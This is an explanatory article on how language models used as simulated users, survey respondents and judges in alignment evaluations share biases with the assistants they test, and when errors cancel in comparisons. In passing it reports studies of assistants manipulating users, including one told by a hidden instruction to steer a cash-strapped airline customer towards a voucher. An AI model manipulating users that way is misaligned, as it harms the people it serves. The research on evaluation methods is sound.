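# When findings from AI-simulated humans hold up despite biases shared with the AI being tested

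## Simulated people in alignment evaluation and the claims built on them

A simulated user is a language model that a researcher has prompted or trained to respond as a person would. Researchers use simulated users to evaluate other AI systems, chiefly chat assistants, because what an assistant does depends on what the user writes. Testing whether an assistant flatters people, misleads them or mishandles a crisis requires a conversation, and in many published tests a second language model plays the user. Such tests are part of alignment evaluation, which measures whether an AI system behaves as its developers and users intend. Because the simulated user and the system under test are both language models, often with similar training, the test can miss errors they share.

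A model can stand in for a person in several roles. It can play the user in a conversation, as in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), where Qwen3.6-27B writes the messages of 30 invented personas, some of them delusional, over 16 turns with a chatbot. A model can also answer a survey on behalf of a population. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, prompted six models to answer as randomly chosen people from 12 countries. A third role is the target of persuasion. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, gave their simulated target a belief of at most 20 on a scale of 100 and had the system under test try to raise it through argument. Finally, a model can be the judge, which reads the finished transcript and scores it in place of a human rater.

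*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) credits Argyle et al. (2023) and Aher et al. (2023) with popularising "silicon samples", which are survey samples made of a language model's answers when it is given a respondent's demographic description. Also in 2023, AlpacaFarm, a research framework from Stanford, used prompted language models in place of the paid raters who compare chatbot answers.

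*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 assistants for manipulation in 1,000 scenarios, using the same model as simulated user and judge. Each scenario contains a user profile with personality traits and weak points, a situation, an opening question, and an instruction that only the assistant sees. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the user, who might ask for help with a purchase, and the conversation runs for four turns. GPT-4o also rates the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, such as false urgency or emotional blackmail. A separate index measures the simulated user's resistance, from 0 for complete capitulation to 1 for full independence. Four assistants each averaged more than 30 points in total. Across models and types of scenario, the manipulation score and the user's resistance had a correlation of about −0.89.

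No humans took part in those conversations. Fourteen annotators scored 1,680 samples from six of the assistants, which checks the judge but not whether a person with the same profile would have given way where GPT-4o did. Three of the 13 assistants come from OpenAI, as GPT-4o does, and Gemini-3.1-pro, one of the systems tested, generated most of the scenarios.

Some researchers avoid the question of human susceptibility by measuring only the assistant. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an airline customer, short of money, who asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant, which has a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, recommends it and cites the customer's tight finances as the reason. Jiang and colleagues measure what the assistant writes and leave it to human studies whether customers follow the advice. That narrowing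 is defensible, but it limits what the results can show about effects on people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant on 10,101 real participants and found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether they worked. Measuring effects therefore requires people or a stand-in for them.

The most obvious reasons for using simulated people are money and time. Roy (2025), in the master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, acknowledges that human sceptics would have been ideal, but used models because time and resources were limited. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI*, add repeatability. A simulator can restart from the same point with every assistant being tested, which a person who has already had the conversation cannot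 do. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) therefore uses the same user model, prompts and settings for all the systems it compares. Simulation also spares people harm, which is why *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of counselling chatbots, uses no human subjects.

### Where the circularity enters

The first source is overlapping training text. Developers train their models on much of the same public writing, so the models can pick up the same misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. With three wrong options, the two would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance, but on one leaderboard of 71 models they did so about 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture overlapped more. So did more accurate models,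 even when they shared neither, so using another company's model as the simulator reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. Answering exam questions is quite different from simulating human behaviour, but Zerhoudi found a similar pattern in simulated survey respondents, where more than half of the variance in error was common to all six models.

Preference training is a second source of shared bias. After initial training, developers tune an assistant towards replies that raters prefer, usually with a reward model, which learns from the ratings and then scores new replies automatically. Balog and Zhai point out that a reward model is in effect a user simulator, so the assistant has already been through a long optimisation against one simulated user before an evaluator tests it with another. If the two simulators share a preference that people lack, the assistant will do well where the evaluator's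 simulator is wrong about people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) provides evidence of such a preference. It found that models respond more to surface formatting than do members of an online forum who mark the replies that changed their minds.

Two models are most closely tied when one has learned from the other's output. *Preference Leakage* (2025) trained "student" models on text written by a generator model, then had a judge model rate the students. The judge's bias towards students of a related generator averaged 23.6% when judge and generator were the same model and 19.3% when the generator had learned from the judge's output. It fell to 8.9% for two models of one series, and to 2.8% for models of one family but different series. Judges also favour related models when neither has learned from the other. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found extra support for candidates from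 the judge's own family in panels where no judge rated its own output. Adjusting for how probable the judge model found the candidate's wording reduced the effect by 61%, so familiarity of style seems to explain a good part of it.

Outside such controlled set-ups, the sources of shared error are hard to tell apart. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two quite different kinds of automated judge and found that they made errors in the same places. Possible explanations included shared training, over-literal reading and a reluctance to award top marks, but the data were not enough to distinguish between them. An evaluator who does not know why errors overlap cannot predict where else they will, and has to measure the overlap in each new setting.

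All this differs from ordinary random error, which more runs reduce. Suppose the simulator is off by an amount $b$ on average, and single runs scatter around that average with variance $\sigma^2$. The mean of $n$ independent runs then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

More runs shrink the second term but not the first. Suppose an assistant would mislead 32% of real users and 40% of simulated ones. A hundred simulated conversations give an estimate of roughly 40% plus or minus ten points, a range that includes the true 32%. Ten thousand narrow the margin to one point, and the range no longer includes the true figure. ImpactBench cut the disagreement between repeated conversations from 18.9% to 6.1% by giving the simulator fixed objectives for set turns. This improved repeatability, but simulated conversations can closely resemble each other and still differ from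 anything a person would write.

Adding different simulators reduces only the errors they don't share. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses the value of a group of simulators as an equivalent number of human respondents, and shared errors cap that number. Because simulators can agree by making the same error, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

### Five kinds of claim

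A shared error does more or less damage depending on what the evaluator concludes from the test. A manipulation test like that of Yue and colleagues could support at least five conclusions, and different facts would refute each one.

One kind of claim is a ranking, such as that assistant A manipulates more than assistant B. It is false if real users and human judges would put the two in a different order. An error that raises both scores equally does not change the order, but a differential bias, which favours one assistant, can reverse it. Yue and colleagues report that the more capable assistants tended to score higher for manipulation, except for GPT-5.4, and suggest that its alignment training or safety constraints may be the reason. They may well be right, but GPT-5.4 is also the only assistant in that capable group from the same company as the simulated user and the judge, and leniency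 towards a related model would produce the same result.

In screening and piloting, evaluators use simulation only to choose which cases, designs or systems to test with human participants first. They claim that the selected cases are a better use of the budget for human testing than the rest, which is wrong if the discarded cases contain just as many problems. Evaluators can discover this only by testing some of the discarded cases with people too, which reduces the savings.

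Generating hypotheses requires even less of a simulation. If a simulated user yields to flattery but resists false urgency, researchers can test whether people do the same, and no single hypothesis has to be true. But simulation is a good source of hypotheses only if they survive human tests more often than hypotheses from the existing literature or from guesswork.

Estimating a level, meaning an absolute quantity such as the share of customers whom an assistant would talk out of a refund, is far more vulnerable to simulation error than comparing two systems, because there is no second system whose error might offset the first. The estimate is false if it differs from the human figure by more than an equivalence margin, the largest error the evaluator will accept, fixed before seeing the human data. Zerhoudi's margin for survey answers was ten percentage points. *LLMs struggle to simulate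 human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 British participants who read online comments and then restated their opinions. The simulated participants changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by less each time, so estimates based on them would overstate how many people were persuaded and understate the typical size of the change.

In confirmation, the last case, a researcher states a claim in advance, such as that a warning label makes users less likely to take manipulative advice, and tests it using a procedure with a stated false-positive rate. If the effect is absent or reversed in real people, the claim is false. Simulator error can also raise the actual false-positive rate above the stated one, which makes a positive result weaker evidence than it appears, even if the claim is true.

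### Four kinds of validity and two strategies

Methodologists group the ways a study can mislead into four categories, and simulation provides an example of each. One category, construct validity, concerns how well a measure matches the concept it is used to measure. CogManip's resistance index is used to measure a person's ability to withstand manipulation. But *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* found that models give less weight than people do to emotional appeals and more to signals of credibility, so an assistant that manipulates people through their emotions could look safer than it is.

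An experiment has internal validity if only the factor the experimenter varied caused the difference in the results. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) found that stating one preference in a simulated user's description also shifts the user's choices on unrelated matters. So if a simulated user with an "anxious" profile gives in more often than one with a "calm" profile, the cause may be mostly something other than anxiety.

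External validity is the extent to which a result carries over to other people and settings. Even results from human participants carry over poorly in this area, since Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between participants in Britain, the United States and India. *SimAI* (2026) tested three assistants on 42 simulated vulnerable users, but leaves open whether its safety findings would hold with experts playing the users or with real patients.

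Statistical-conclusion validity is whether the data support the stated effect and its uncertainty. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration in which a model's labels matched the human ones 90% of the time. A regression using the model's labels gave an estimate about 30% off, with 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The small labeling errors had this effect because they were correlated with the variables in the analysis.

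It also matters when researchers collect the human evidence. Hullman and colleagues take the names of two strategies from Kozlowski and Evans's *Simulating Subjects* (2025). In *validate-then-simulate*, researchers collect human responses on some cases, show that the simulator reproduces them, and then rely on the simulator for related cases without human data. In *simulate-then-validate*, they run many candidate designs or hypotheses through the simulator and test the promising ones on people. The second strategy suits screening and hypothesis generation because the candidates the simulator favors are still tested on people. Anthis and colleagues, in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), regard simulations as already usable for pilot and exploratory work of that kind.

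Validate-then-simulate relies on the simulator for the final result, and researchers use it when they want levels or confirmed effects. Hullman and colleagues object that it offers no statistical guarantee. A simulator may match the human results of a published study because the study was in its training text, and they note that of 53 comparisons of models with human subjects in a review by Anthis and colleagues, only one used new scenarios. Kozlowski and Evans are hopeful about simulation but still consider validation against human data essential. AI evaluations usually test a new assistant, and a simulator's good match with people who talked to last year's assistants is weak evidence of how people will respond to this year's.

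## Which errors cancel in a comparison

A comparison of two systems can be right even when the simulated figure for each is wrong, because subtraction removes whatever error the two figures share. Let $r_A$ be the share of real users whom assistant A would talk into something harmful, and $r_B$ the share for assistant B. A simulator gives instead

$$s_A = r_A + b_A, \qquad s_B = r_B + b_B,$$

where $b_A$ and $b_B$ are its average errors, or biases, with each assistant. The simulated gap is then

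$$s_B - s_A = (r_B - r_A) + (b_B - b_A).$$

The simulated gap between assistants A and B equals the true gap exactly when the simulation's biases, $b_A$ and $b_B$, are equal, however large they are. If B is the more harmful assistant, the simulation ranks A as more harmful only when $b_A - b_B > r_B - r_A$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the true levels of harm. This means the biases must differ by more than the true gap, and in the opposite direction. A difference in bias in the same direction as the true gap exaggerates the gap but doesn't change the ranking.

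Suppose the true rates are 12% for A and 20% for B. A simulator that adds 25 points to both gives 37% and 45%. The eight-point gap is still correct, but both rates are too high, and the ratio between them falls from 1.67 to 1.22. Suppose instead that the simulator adds 25 points to A and only 12 to B, perhaps because B relies on a kind of argument that moves people more than it moves the simulated user. The simulated rates are then 37% and 32%, which is the wrong order, because the 13-point difference in bias is larger than the eight-point difference between the true rates.

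A simulator's accuracy on individual rates is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in comparisons. Suppose two assistants have true rates of 17% and 20%. A simulator that is off by only two points on each, but in opposite directions, gives 19% and 18% and gets the order wrong. One that is 25 points too high on both gives 42% and 45% and gets the order right. Mistakes are more likely when the true rates are close, because a small difference between the biases can then reverse the order. An evaluator with reason to believe that the biases differ by at most $d$ points can trust the direction of any simulated gap larger than $d$, but not of a smaller one.

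Only systematic error cancels in a comparison. The variance of a difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances, so the difference has more random error than either average alone. Evaluators can reduce some of this error by giving both assistants the same personas and opening messages, since a persona that yields easily then raises both averages.

The same arithmetic applies when comparing groups of people. Zerhoudi separates the error in simulated survey answers into a part that is constant across countries and parts that vary by country or by simulator. Comparing two countries cancels the constant part but not the others.

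### Errors that keep the order but not the distance

Some errors multiply rates instead of adding a constant number of points. If a simulator doubles every rate, the gap between two assistants doubles too, but their ratio stays correct. Other errors multiply the odds, meaning the number of users who give in for each one who does not. Many statistical models use odds because multiplying them never pushes a rate below 0% or above 100%. The table applies several errors to the same two assistants.

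| Error in the simulator | A (true 12%) | B (true 20%) | Gap (true 8 points) | Ratio (true 1.67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 25 points to both | 37% | 45% | 8 | 1.22 |
| Doubles both rates | 24% | 40% | 16 | 1.67 |
| Multiplies both odds by 4.3 | 37% | 52% | 15 | 1.40 |
| Compresses: 10 points plus 0.39 of the true rate | 15% | 18% | 3 | 1.21 |
| Adds 25 points to A and 12 to B | 37% | 32% | −5 | 0.86 |

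Human data on only one assistant aren't enough to determine which form the error takes. Suppose the simulation gives rates of 37% for assistant A and 45% for assistant B, and a human study finds that A's true rate is 12%. If the error is additive, B's true rate is 20%. If it is multiplicative, B's rate is 14.6%, and if it acts on the odds, 16.0%. B is worse in all three cases, but the gap ranges from 2.6 to 8 percentage points.

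The order survives in the first four rows because the same rule turns true rates into simulated ones for both assistants, and under that rule a higher true rate always gives a higher simulated rate. Compression, in the fourth row, is a common case. If the simulated rate is $a + c\,r$ with $c$ between 0 and 1, the two biases differ by $(1-c)$ times the true gap, which is too little to reverse the order. But compression leaves less room for further error. With $c = 0.39$, an eight-point gap shrinks to about three, so an additional differential bias of just over three points is enough to change the order.

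The figure of 0.39 comes from *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), which used an archive of experiments from the website Upworthy. Each experiment randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. In 417 of the experiments, one headline was a question and the other was not. Among real visitors, the question format lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, which predicted a typical reader's click rate ten times for each headline, also predicted a drop, but of only 0.045 points, or 39% of the human effect. Because the model was forecasting an average rather than playing individual readers, the result is only indirect evidence about simulated users in conversation.

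*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by replacing human responses with model responses under the same design and analysis. The models could reproduce the existence and direction of an effect, but not necessarily its size or how strongly it varied across groups. The second limitation is as serious for an evaluator as the first. For example, getting the overall direction right does not support a claim that an assistant is especially dangerous for older users, because that claim depends on how the effect varies across groups.

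Floors and ceilings can erase even the ranking of the assistants. If two assistants have true rates of 78% and 92%, a simulator that would add 25 points to each puts both at 100%. The cap makes the errors unequal, at 22 and eight points, and the assistants tie. A simulated user that never gives in has the same effect at the bottom of the scale. Evaluators can often detect this problem without human data, because the simulated rates cluster near one end, and they can respond by writing harder or easier scenarios.

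### Two conditions for putting a model in place of people

In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) consider the general case in which a researcher replaces a costly human measurement with a model's output and then uses that output to estimate something, such as an average or the effect of a treatment. They give two conditions under which the substitution is safe.

One condition is that there is no training leakage, which occurs when a model matches a study because the results were in its training text. The test cases must therefore be no more likely than the rest of the target population to have been in that text. Ludwig and colleagues demonstrated leakage by giving GPT-4o the first half of descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress. It completed 344 of them word for word. Telling it to ignore anything later than the bill's date reduced the number only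 to 330. The researchers recommend using models with published weights and testing them on material that appeared after the weights were published.

Leakage can bias a comparison by affecting one side more than the other. Suppose a simulator's training text included a human study of assistant B, so it reports B's true rate of 20%. Assistant A is new, so the simulator adds its usual 25 points to A's true rate of 12% and reports 37%. The error no longer cancels because it affects only A, and A wrongly appears to have the higher rate. This risk is greater when comparing a new assistant with a well-studied older one than when comparing two new assistants.

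The other condition concerns what statisticians call moment conditions, which define many statistics as the value that makes some average equal zero. The mean, for instance, is the number from which deviations average zero. Replacing human responses with the model's is harmless if that average stays the same. Individual responses can be wrong as long as their errors cancel in that average. The errors have to average zero when the researcher is estimating a level, but a gap between two assistants only needs the average error to be the same for both, which is a much weaker requirement.

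Ludwig and colleagues give the exact bias in a regression estimate when the simulated quantity is the outcome. The bias equals the coefficient from regressing the model's errors on the explanatory variable. If that variable marks which assistant the user talked to, the coefficient is the average error with B minus the average error with A, or $b_B - b_A$, the same term as before. The result also covers variables such as age. A simulator that overstates everyone's gullibility equally still gives the right slope for age, but one that overstates it more for old people gives too steep a slope.

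Errors in the model's output do not cancel when that output is the explanatory variable. Random errors usually weaken the estimated relationship, and errors related to the outcome can bias it in either direction. The problem is worse if both variables come from the same model. CogManip reports a strong correlation between manipulation and resistance, but GPT-4o was both user and judge, which is a reason to doubt the result. If GPT-4o tends to give in to the same phrases it marks as manipulative, that alone would produce such a correlation, whether or not those phrases work on people. The same shared bias would cancel in a comparison of two averages.

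Researchers can check indirectly whether errors are unrelated to the thing being studied. Ludwig and colleagues had four OpenAI models label the policy area of 10,000 bills using a range of prompts, then regressed the labels on facts about each bill's sponsor, such as party. The estimates varied substantially across models and prompts. They would have agreed if each model and prompt had made errors at the same rate for both parties, because the errors would have cancelled. Labelling bills differs from simulating a person, but the result is a reason to test for equal errors rather than assume them.

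### Accurate answers and wrong estimates

Even an accurate simulator can get a comparison wrong. Ludwig and colleagues show that limiting the size of the errors limits the bias in the final estimate, but that errors within the limit can still correlate with the variable of interest. Suppose every simulated rate is within five points of the true one. Assistants with true rates of 12% and 20% can still come out at 17% and 15%, an error of ten points in the gap between them.

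The same thing happens with individual answers. Suppose a judge decides whether the user was persuaded in each conversation, and is right 90% of the time with both assistants. With A, all its mistakes are false alarms, so the measured persuasion rate is 22% instead of the true 12%. With B, all its mistakes are missed cases, so the measured rate is 10% instead of the true 20%. An evaluator who checked the judge against human labels would see 90% accuracy for each assistant and have no warning that the comparison had reversed.

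Errors do less damage, but still some, when they are equally likely in every conversation. If the judge has a 10% chance of getting each conversation wrong, regardless of the assistant or the true answer, then a true rate of $r$ is measured as $0.1 + 0.8r$. The two assistants, whose true rates are 12% and 20%, score 19.6% and 26%, so the eight-point gap is again compressed, this time to 6.4 points.

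The earlier example of 90% accurate labels badly biasing a regression comes from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. They used artificial data, so they knew the true answer. They write that uncorrected labels are safe only if the errors are random and average zero at every value of the explanatory variables, which is rarely the case. The even-handed judge above doesn't meet this condition, since its average error is 7.6 points for A and six for B.

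In that demonstration, the 95% confidence intervals contain the truth only 40% of the time. If the estimate is roughly normal and its standard error is correct, this implies a bias of about 2.2 standard errors. Four times as much data would halve the standard error, so the same bias would equal 4.4 standard errors and the interval would contain the truth less than 1% of the time. Simulated conversations are cheap enough that evaluators can easily generate that much data.

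### Simulated outcomes as surrogates

Persson and colleagues at Spotify ask when a company could replace people with language models in an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product. They borrow the idea of a surrogate endpoint from medical statistics, where one measurement stands in for a slower or costlier one, as tumour growth does for death from cancer. They treat the simulated response as a surrogate for the human response, so it can still be useful if its level or scale is wrong. A researcher uses a calibration sample, which contains both simulated and human responses, to learn what human response to expect for each simulated one, and then applies that conversion to new simulations.

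This works under two assumptions. *Surrogacy* requires that, once a researcher knows the simulated response and the user's characteristics, knowing which version the user saw adds nothing to the prediction of the human response. In symbols, with $Y$ the human response, $Y^*$ the simulated one, $X$ the user's characteristics and $W$ the version,

$$Y \perp W \mid X, Y^*.$$

*Comparability* requires the relation between simulated and human responses to be the same in the new simulations as in the calibration sample. Together, the two assumptions are weaker than requiring simulated and human responses to have the same distribution, and they allow many more kinds of error than simple subtraction does. The conversion corrects for compression, multiplication and even a uniformly reversed scale.

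A conversion from simulated to human responses can't correct for effects on people that the simulated response doesn't capture. One of the studies of belief change discussed earlier found that models give less weight than people do to emotional appeals. If assistant B works mainly through such appeals and assistant A through citing authorities, then a simulated user who is 40% persuaded by B corresponds to a more strongly persuaded person than one who is 40% persuaded by A. No single conversion is right for both, so the simulated response fails as a surrogate for the human one, which is the same problem as differential bias.

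In artificial data, Persson and colleagues found that the error in the estimated effect grew in proportion to the violation of either assumption. When they added a direct effect that bypassed the simulated response, the estimate was off by about 0.4 for every 1.0 of direct effect. The conversion absorbed the rest, because the version people saw was correlated with the simulated response.

Repeated runs help with one specific problem here. If the researcher learns the conversion from a single noisy response per case, the noise weakens the apparent relation between simulated and human responses. Under a linear model, the estimated effect shrinks to a fraction

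$$R_K = \frac{V}{V + \sigma^2/K}$$

of the true one, where $V$ is the real variation in the simulator's average response among users with the same characteristics, $\sigma^2$ is the scatter between runs of the same case, and $K$ is the number of runs averaged. With deliberately heavy noise and a true effect of 0.30, one run per case gave an estimate of about 0.02 and 200 runs gave about 0.28. In the headline data, most of the improvement came in the first few runs.

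With real headlines, converting the predictions with a straight-line formula helped only a little. Two more flexible methods raised the estimated effect from 0.045 points to 0.079 and 0.072, still only about two thirds of the human effect of 0.116. Persson and colleagues describe this as closing the gap because the remaining difference was within sampling error, but that error was large enough that the true shortfall could have been considerably bigger.

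A second check is better evidence for cancellation. The researchers learned the conversion from the earliest 80% of the experiments and applied it to the latest 20%. The data had changed so much by then that the two distributions overlapped by only about 18%. The formula for the worst possible error gave 3.30, which is uninformative because two effects on a click rate can't differ by more than 2. The actual error was at most 0.013 percentage points. Much of the change was a general shift in click rates over time, which moved both headlines in a pair by about the same amount and so canceled when one rate was subtracted from the other.

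Both results concern a kind of headline that was already in the calibration data. Persson and colleagues argue that for a new kind of treatment, no test on past studies can establish that the simulated responses are valid surrogates. Their test compares average human responses with average converted ones on past treatments. A mismatch refutes surrogacy, provided the conversion was learned correctly, but a match does not confirm it, because a new treatment may affect people through a mechanism that none of the old ones used.

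The paper's own example illustrates this imperfectly. With an artificial new treatment that had such a route, the converted estimate was 0.14 too low on a true effect of 0.72. On the old treatments, where surrogacy held, it was 0.12 too high on a true effect of 0.30, a proportionally larger error. But the argument doesn't depend on this example, because data on old treatments contain no information about a mechanism that only the new one has.

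How much this matters depends on how new the assistant is and what the simulator was trained on. Persson and colleagues consider surrogacy unlikely for a general-purpose model with only a prompt, unless its general knowledge happens to capture both how users normally behave and how the treatment changes their behaviour. Training on records of real users makes the simulator's behaviour more realistic, but if the records contain no experiments, the model can't learn treatment effects from them. The best case is a model trained on the results of experiments similar to the new one. Most simulated users in alignment tests are general-purpose models, however, and the assistants that evaluators most want to test are those that do something new. Unlike a test on people, which is correct by design, an A/B test on simulated responses is correct "only by assumption", according to Persson and colleagues.

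### The surrogate paradox

In a well-known medical case, a surrogate measure favored drugs that increased deaths. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, are more likely to die of heart disease, so it seemed that drugs that suppress arrhythmias would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, to 755 patients and a placebo to 743. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the trial ended early, after an average of ten months of follow-up, because patients on the drugs were dying of arrhythmia at 3.6 times the rate of the placebo group. Their overall death rate was 2.5 times as high.

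*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) defines the surrogate paradox as a case in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better true outcome, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. To construct a corresponding case with simulated users, suppose a developer updates an assistant to make it less manipulative and tests the old and new versions on two topics.

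| Topic | Version | Simulated users persuaded | Real users persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Old | 60% | 40% |
| Shopping | New | 52% | 46% |
| Politics | Old | 20% | 10% |
| Politics | New | 12% | 16% |

In these invented figures, simulated and real persuasion have a correlation of 0.92 across the four rows, which many researchers would accept as good validation. Yet the simulation shows the update reducing persuasion by eight points on each topic, when it actually increases persuasion by six. The correlation comes from the difference between shopping and politics and is no evidence of the update's effect. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* makes the same distinction for cancer trials, where a surrogate can predict which patients survive even though a treatment's effect on the surrogate does not predict its effect on survival. In the terms of the earlier derivation, the simulator's bias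 falls by 14 points between versions, more than the true difference of six.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways the paradox can arise, and each has a counterpart here. First, the treatment may have a direct effect on the true outcome that opposes its effect through the surrogate. For example, an update might remove false urgency, which sways the simulated user, and add emotional warmth, which sways real people. Second, something else may cause both the surrogate and the true outcome, as the topic does in the table. Third, the treatment may change the surrogate in some people and the true outcome in others. For example, an update could make simulated teenagers more resistant in conversations where real teenagers would have resisted anyway, while making real pensioners easier to persuade. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes turning the three causes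 into questions for researchers to answer before relying on a surrogate. If the answer to each is "probably not", the surrogate deserves more confidence, though the assessment remains subjective.

There is also a formal guarantee. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, which it credits to Parast and colleagues (2024), that together rule the paradox out. Applied to persuasion, and to the claim that a new version persuades more than the old one, they are as follows:

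1. Under either version, people whose simulated counterparts are more persuaded are themselves more likely to be persuaded.
2. The new version shifts the whole distribution of simulated persuasion upwards, so that at every threshold at least as many simulated users exceed it as before.
3. Among people whose simulated counterparts are equally persuaded, the new version does not make real persuasion less likely.

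The third condition is weaker than the surrogacy assumption of Persson and colleagues, which rules out any remaining effect of the version once the simulated response is known. The third condition rules out only a remaining effect in the opposite direction. A claim about which version is worse therefore requires weaker assumptions than a claim about how much worse it is. But simulation alone can verify only the second condition. The other two involve how real people respond to the new version, which the evaluator hoped to avoid measuring.

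The risk of the surrogate paradox depends on the size of the effects as well as their correlation. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues consider sets of trials in which each trial has one effect on the surrogate and one on the true outcome. When the effects are small, some trials have effects with opposite signs even if the two are very strongly correlated, but there can be hardly any risk at a low correlation if both effects are large. Similarly, the danger from differential bias depends on how large the bias is relative to the true gap, so a simulator that reliably separates a reckless assistant from a careful one may be useless for choosing between two careful ones.

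They also report that VanderWeele, a statistician who reviewed ways of assessing the risk, preferred to look across many trials in which researchers had measured both outcomes. Here, the equivalent of a trial is a pair of assistants that both real and simulated users have tried. Even ten thousand conversations with one pair provide only one test of whether the difference between the assistants is in the same direction for simulated and real users.

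## Tests against opinion surveys

Opinion surveys offer a direct test of cancellation, because large numbers of people have already answered the questions. Zerhoudi sampled 60 questions covering 12 countries, including Mexico, Kenya, Germany and Japan, from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of results from the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes surveys. The six models, from four families (Gemma, Mistral, GPT-4o and Qwen), answered each question repeatedly for each country, and their results were averaged to give a simulated share for every answer option. This produced 2,616 levels, such as the share of Kenyans who chose a given option, and 14,388 contrasts, which are the differences in those shares between two countries.

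Both the surveys and the simulations contain sampling error, so Zerhoudi compared the ten-point margin with a 95% confidence interval around each estimated error. The human data support the estimate if the whole interval lies within the margin, contradict it (making it invalid) if the whole interval lies outside, and otherwise leave it unresolved. The typical standard errors, 1.6 points for the human figures and 2.5 for the simulated ones, combine to about three points, so the interval extends roughly six points on each side of the estimated error. The data would therefore support an estimate if its estimated error were three points, contradict it if the error were 17, and leave it unresolved if the error were ten.

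### How much of the error cancels

The analysis splits the error of simulator $s$ on question $q$, country $c$ and answer option $o$ into three parts:

$$e_{s,q,c,o} = a_{q,o} + p_{q,c,o} + m_{s,q,c,o}.$$

Suppose all six simulators overstate support for some option by an average of 15 points across the countries ($a$). In Poland, they all overstate it by another five points ($p$), and one simulator overstates it by three more ($m$). Subtracting that simulator's figure for Japan from its figure for Poland removes $a$ but leaves $p$ and $m$.

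The six simulators shared 58% of the total error variance ($a$ and $p$ together), and 65% of that shared part was constant across countries. About 38% of the total variance therefore cancels in a contrast between countries, but the mean absolute error fell only from 19.9 points for levels to 16.6 for contrasts.

The improvement is small because a contrast contains the leftover errors of two countries instead of one. Averaging the six simulators removes $m$, each one's deviation from their average. A level then has the error $a + p$, while in a contrast $a$ cancels and the error is the difference between two values of $p$. If the leftover errors in the two countries are unrelated, the variance of the contrast's error is $2 \times (1 - 0.65) = 0.70$ of the level's, so its typical error is $\sqrt{0.70}$, or 84%, of the level's. This reduces 19.9 points to 16.7, very close to the measured figure.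 By this reasoning, a contrast is more accurate than a level only if more than half of the shared error is constant. The constant part was 58% for the Pew questions, which implies hardly any gain, and 88% for the World Values questions, which implies that subtraction roughly halves the error. The second figure is less certain because there were fewer World Values questions.

Even after cancellation, the average error was well above the ten-point margin. The human data supported 20% of the contrasts, contradicted 32% and left 48% unresolved. Simulator noise alone left unresolved about a fifth of the contrasts that would otherwise have been settled, so running the simulators more often would cheaply settle some of them.

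### Disagreement as a warning sign

A researcher planning a new study has no human answers to compare with the simulated ones, but can check whether several simulators agree. Zerhoudi measured disagreement as the average distance of the six estimates from their mean. If people choose an option 40% of the time and the simulators put it between 58% and 62%, disagreement is low but the error is about 20 points. Adding the same amount to every estimate moves the mean but leaves the distances from it unchanged, so no measure of spread can detect a fully shared error. Examples of shared errors are easy to find. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compared GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama models with respondents to a US election survey, and all three models gave too many socially desirable answers on average.

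Disagreement still predicted which contrasts were wrong, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for levels. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen invalid estimate has higher disagreement than a randomly chosen valid one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Zerhoudi attributes the higher AUC for contrasts to their cancelling the constant error that disagreement cannot detect.

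That explanation is incomplete, since disagreement among the simulators cannot reveal $p$ either. All six share $p$, and it is the whole error of a contrast averaged across them. Disagreement must therefore predict contrast errors indirectly. One likely reason is that six independent errors rarely average exactly zero. The decomposition counts the remainder as shared error, and the remainder tends to be larger where the individual errors are more scattered. Even with six fully independent simulators, a sixth of the variance would appear as shared.

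Easy cases may also account for some of the 0.87. If people and simulators alike almost never choose an option, every difference between countries is close to zero, so the simulators agree and the contrast is valid. When Zerhoudi kept only the option the simulators chose most often on each question, the AUC fell to 0.61 for contrasts and 0.35 for levels. A score below 0.5 means agreement was, if anything, a sign of error. On questions with ordered answers, the scores were 0.72 for contrasts between average responses and 0.51 for the averages themselves. Contrasts scored higher than levels in every version, but an evaluator shouldn't expect 0.87 elsewhere.

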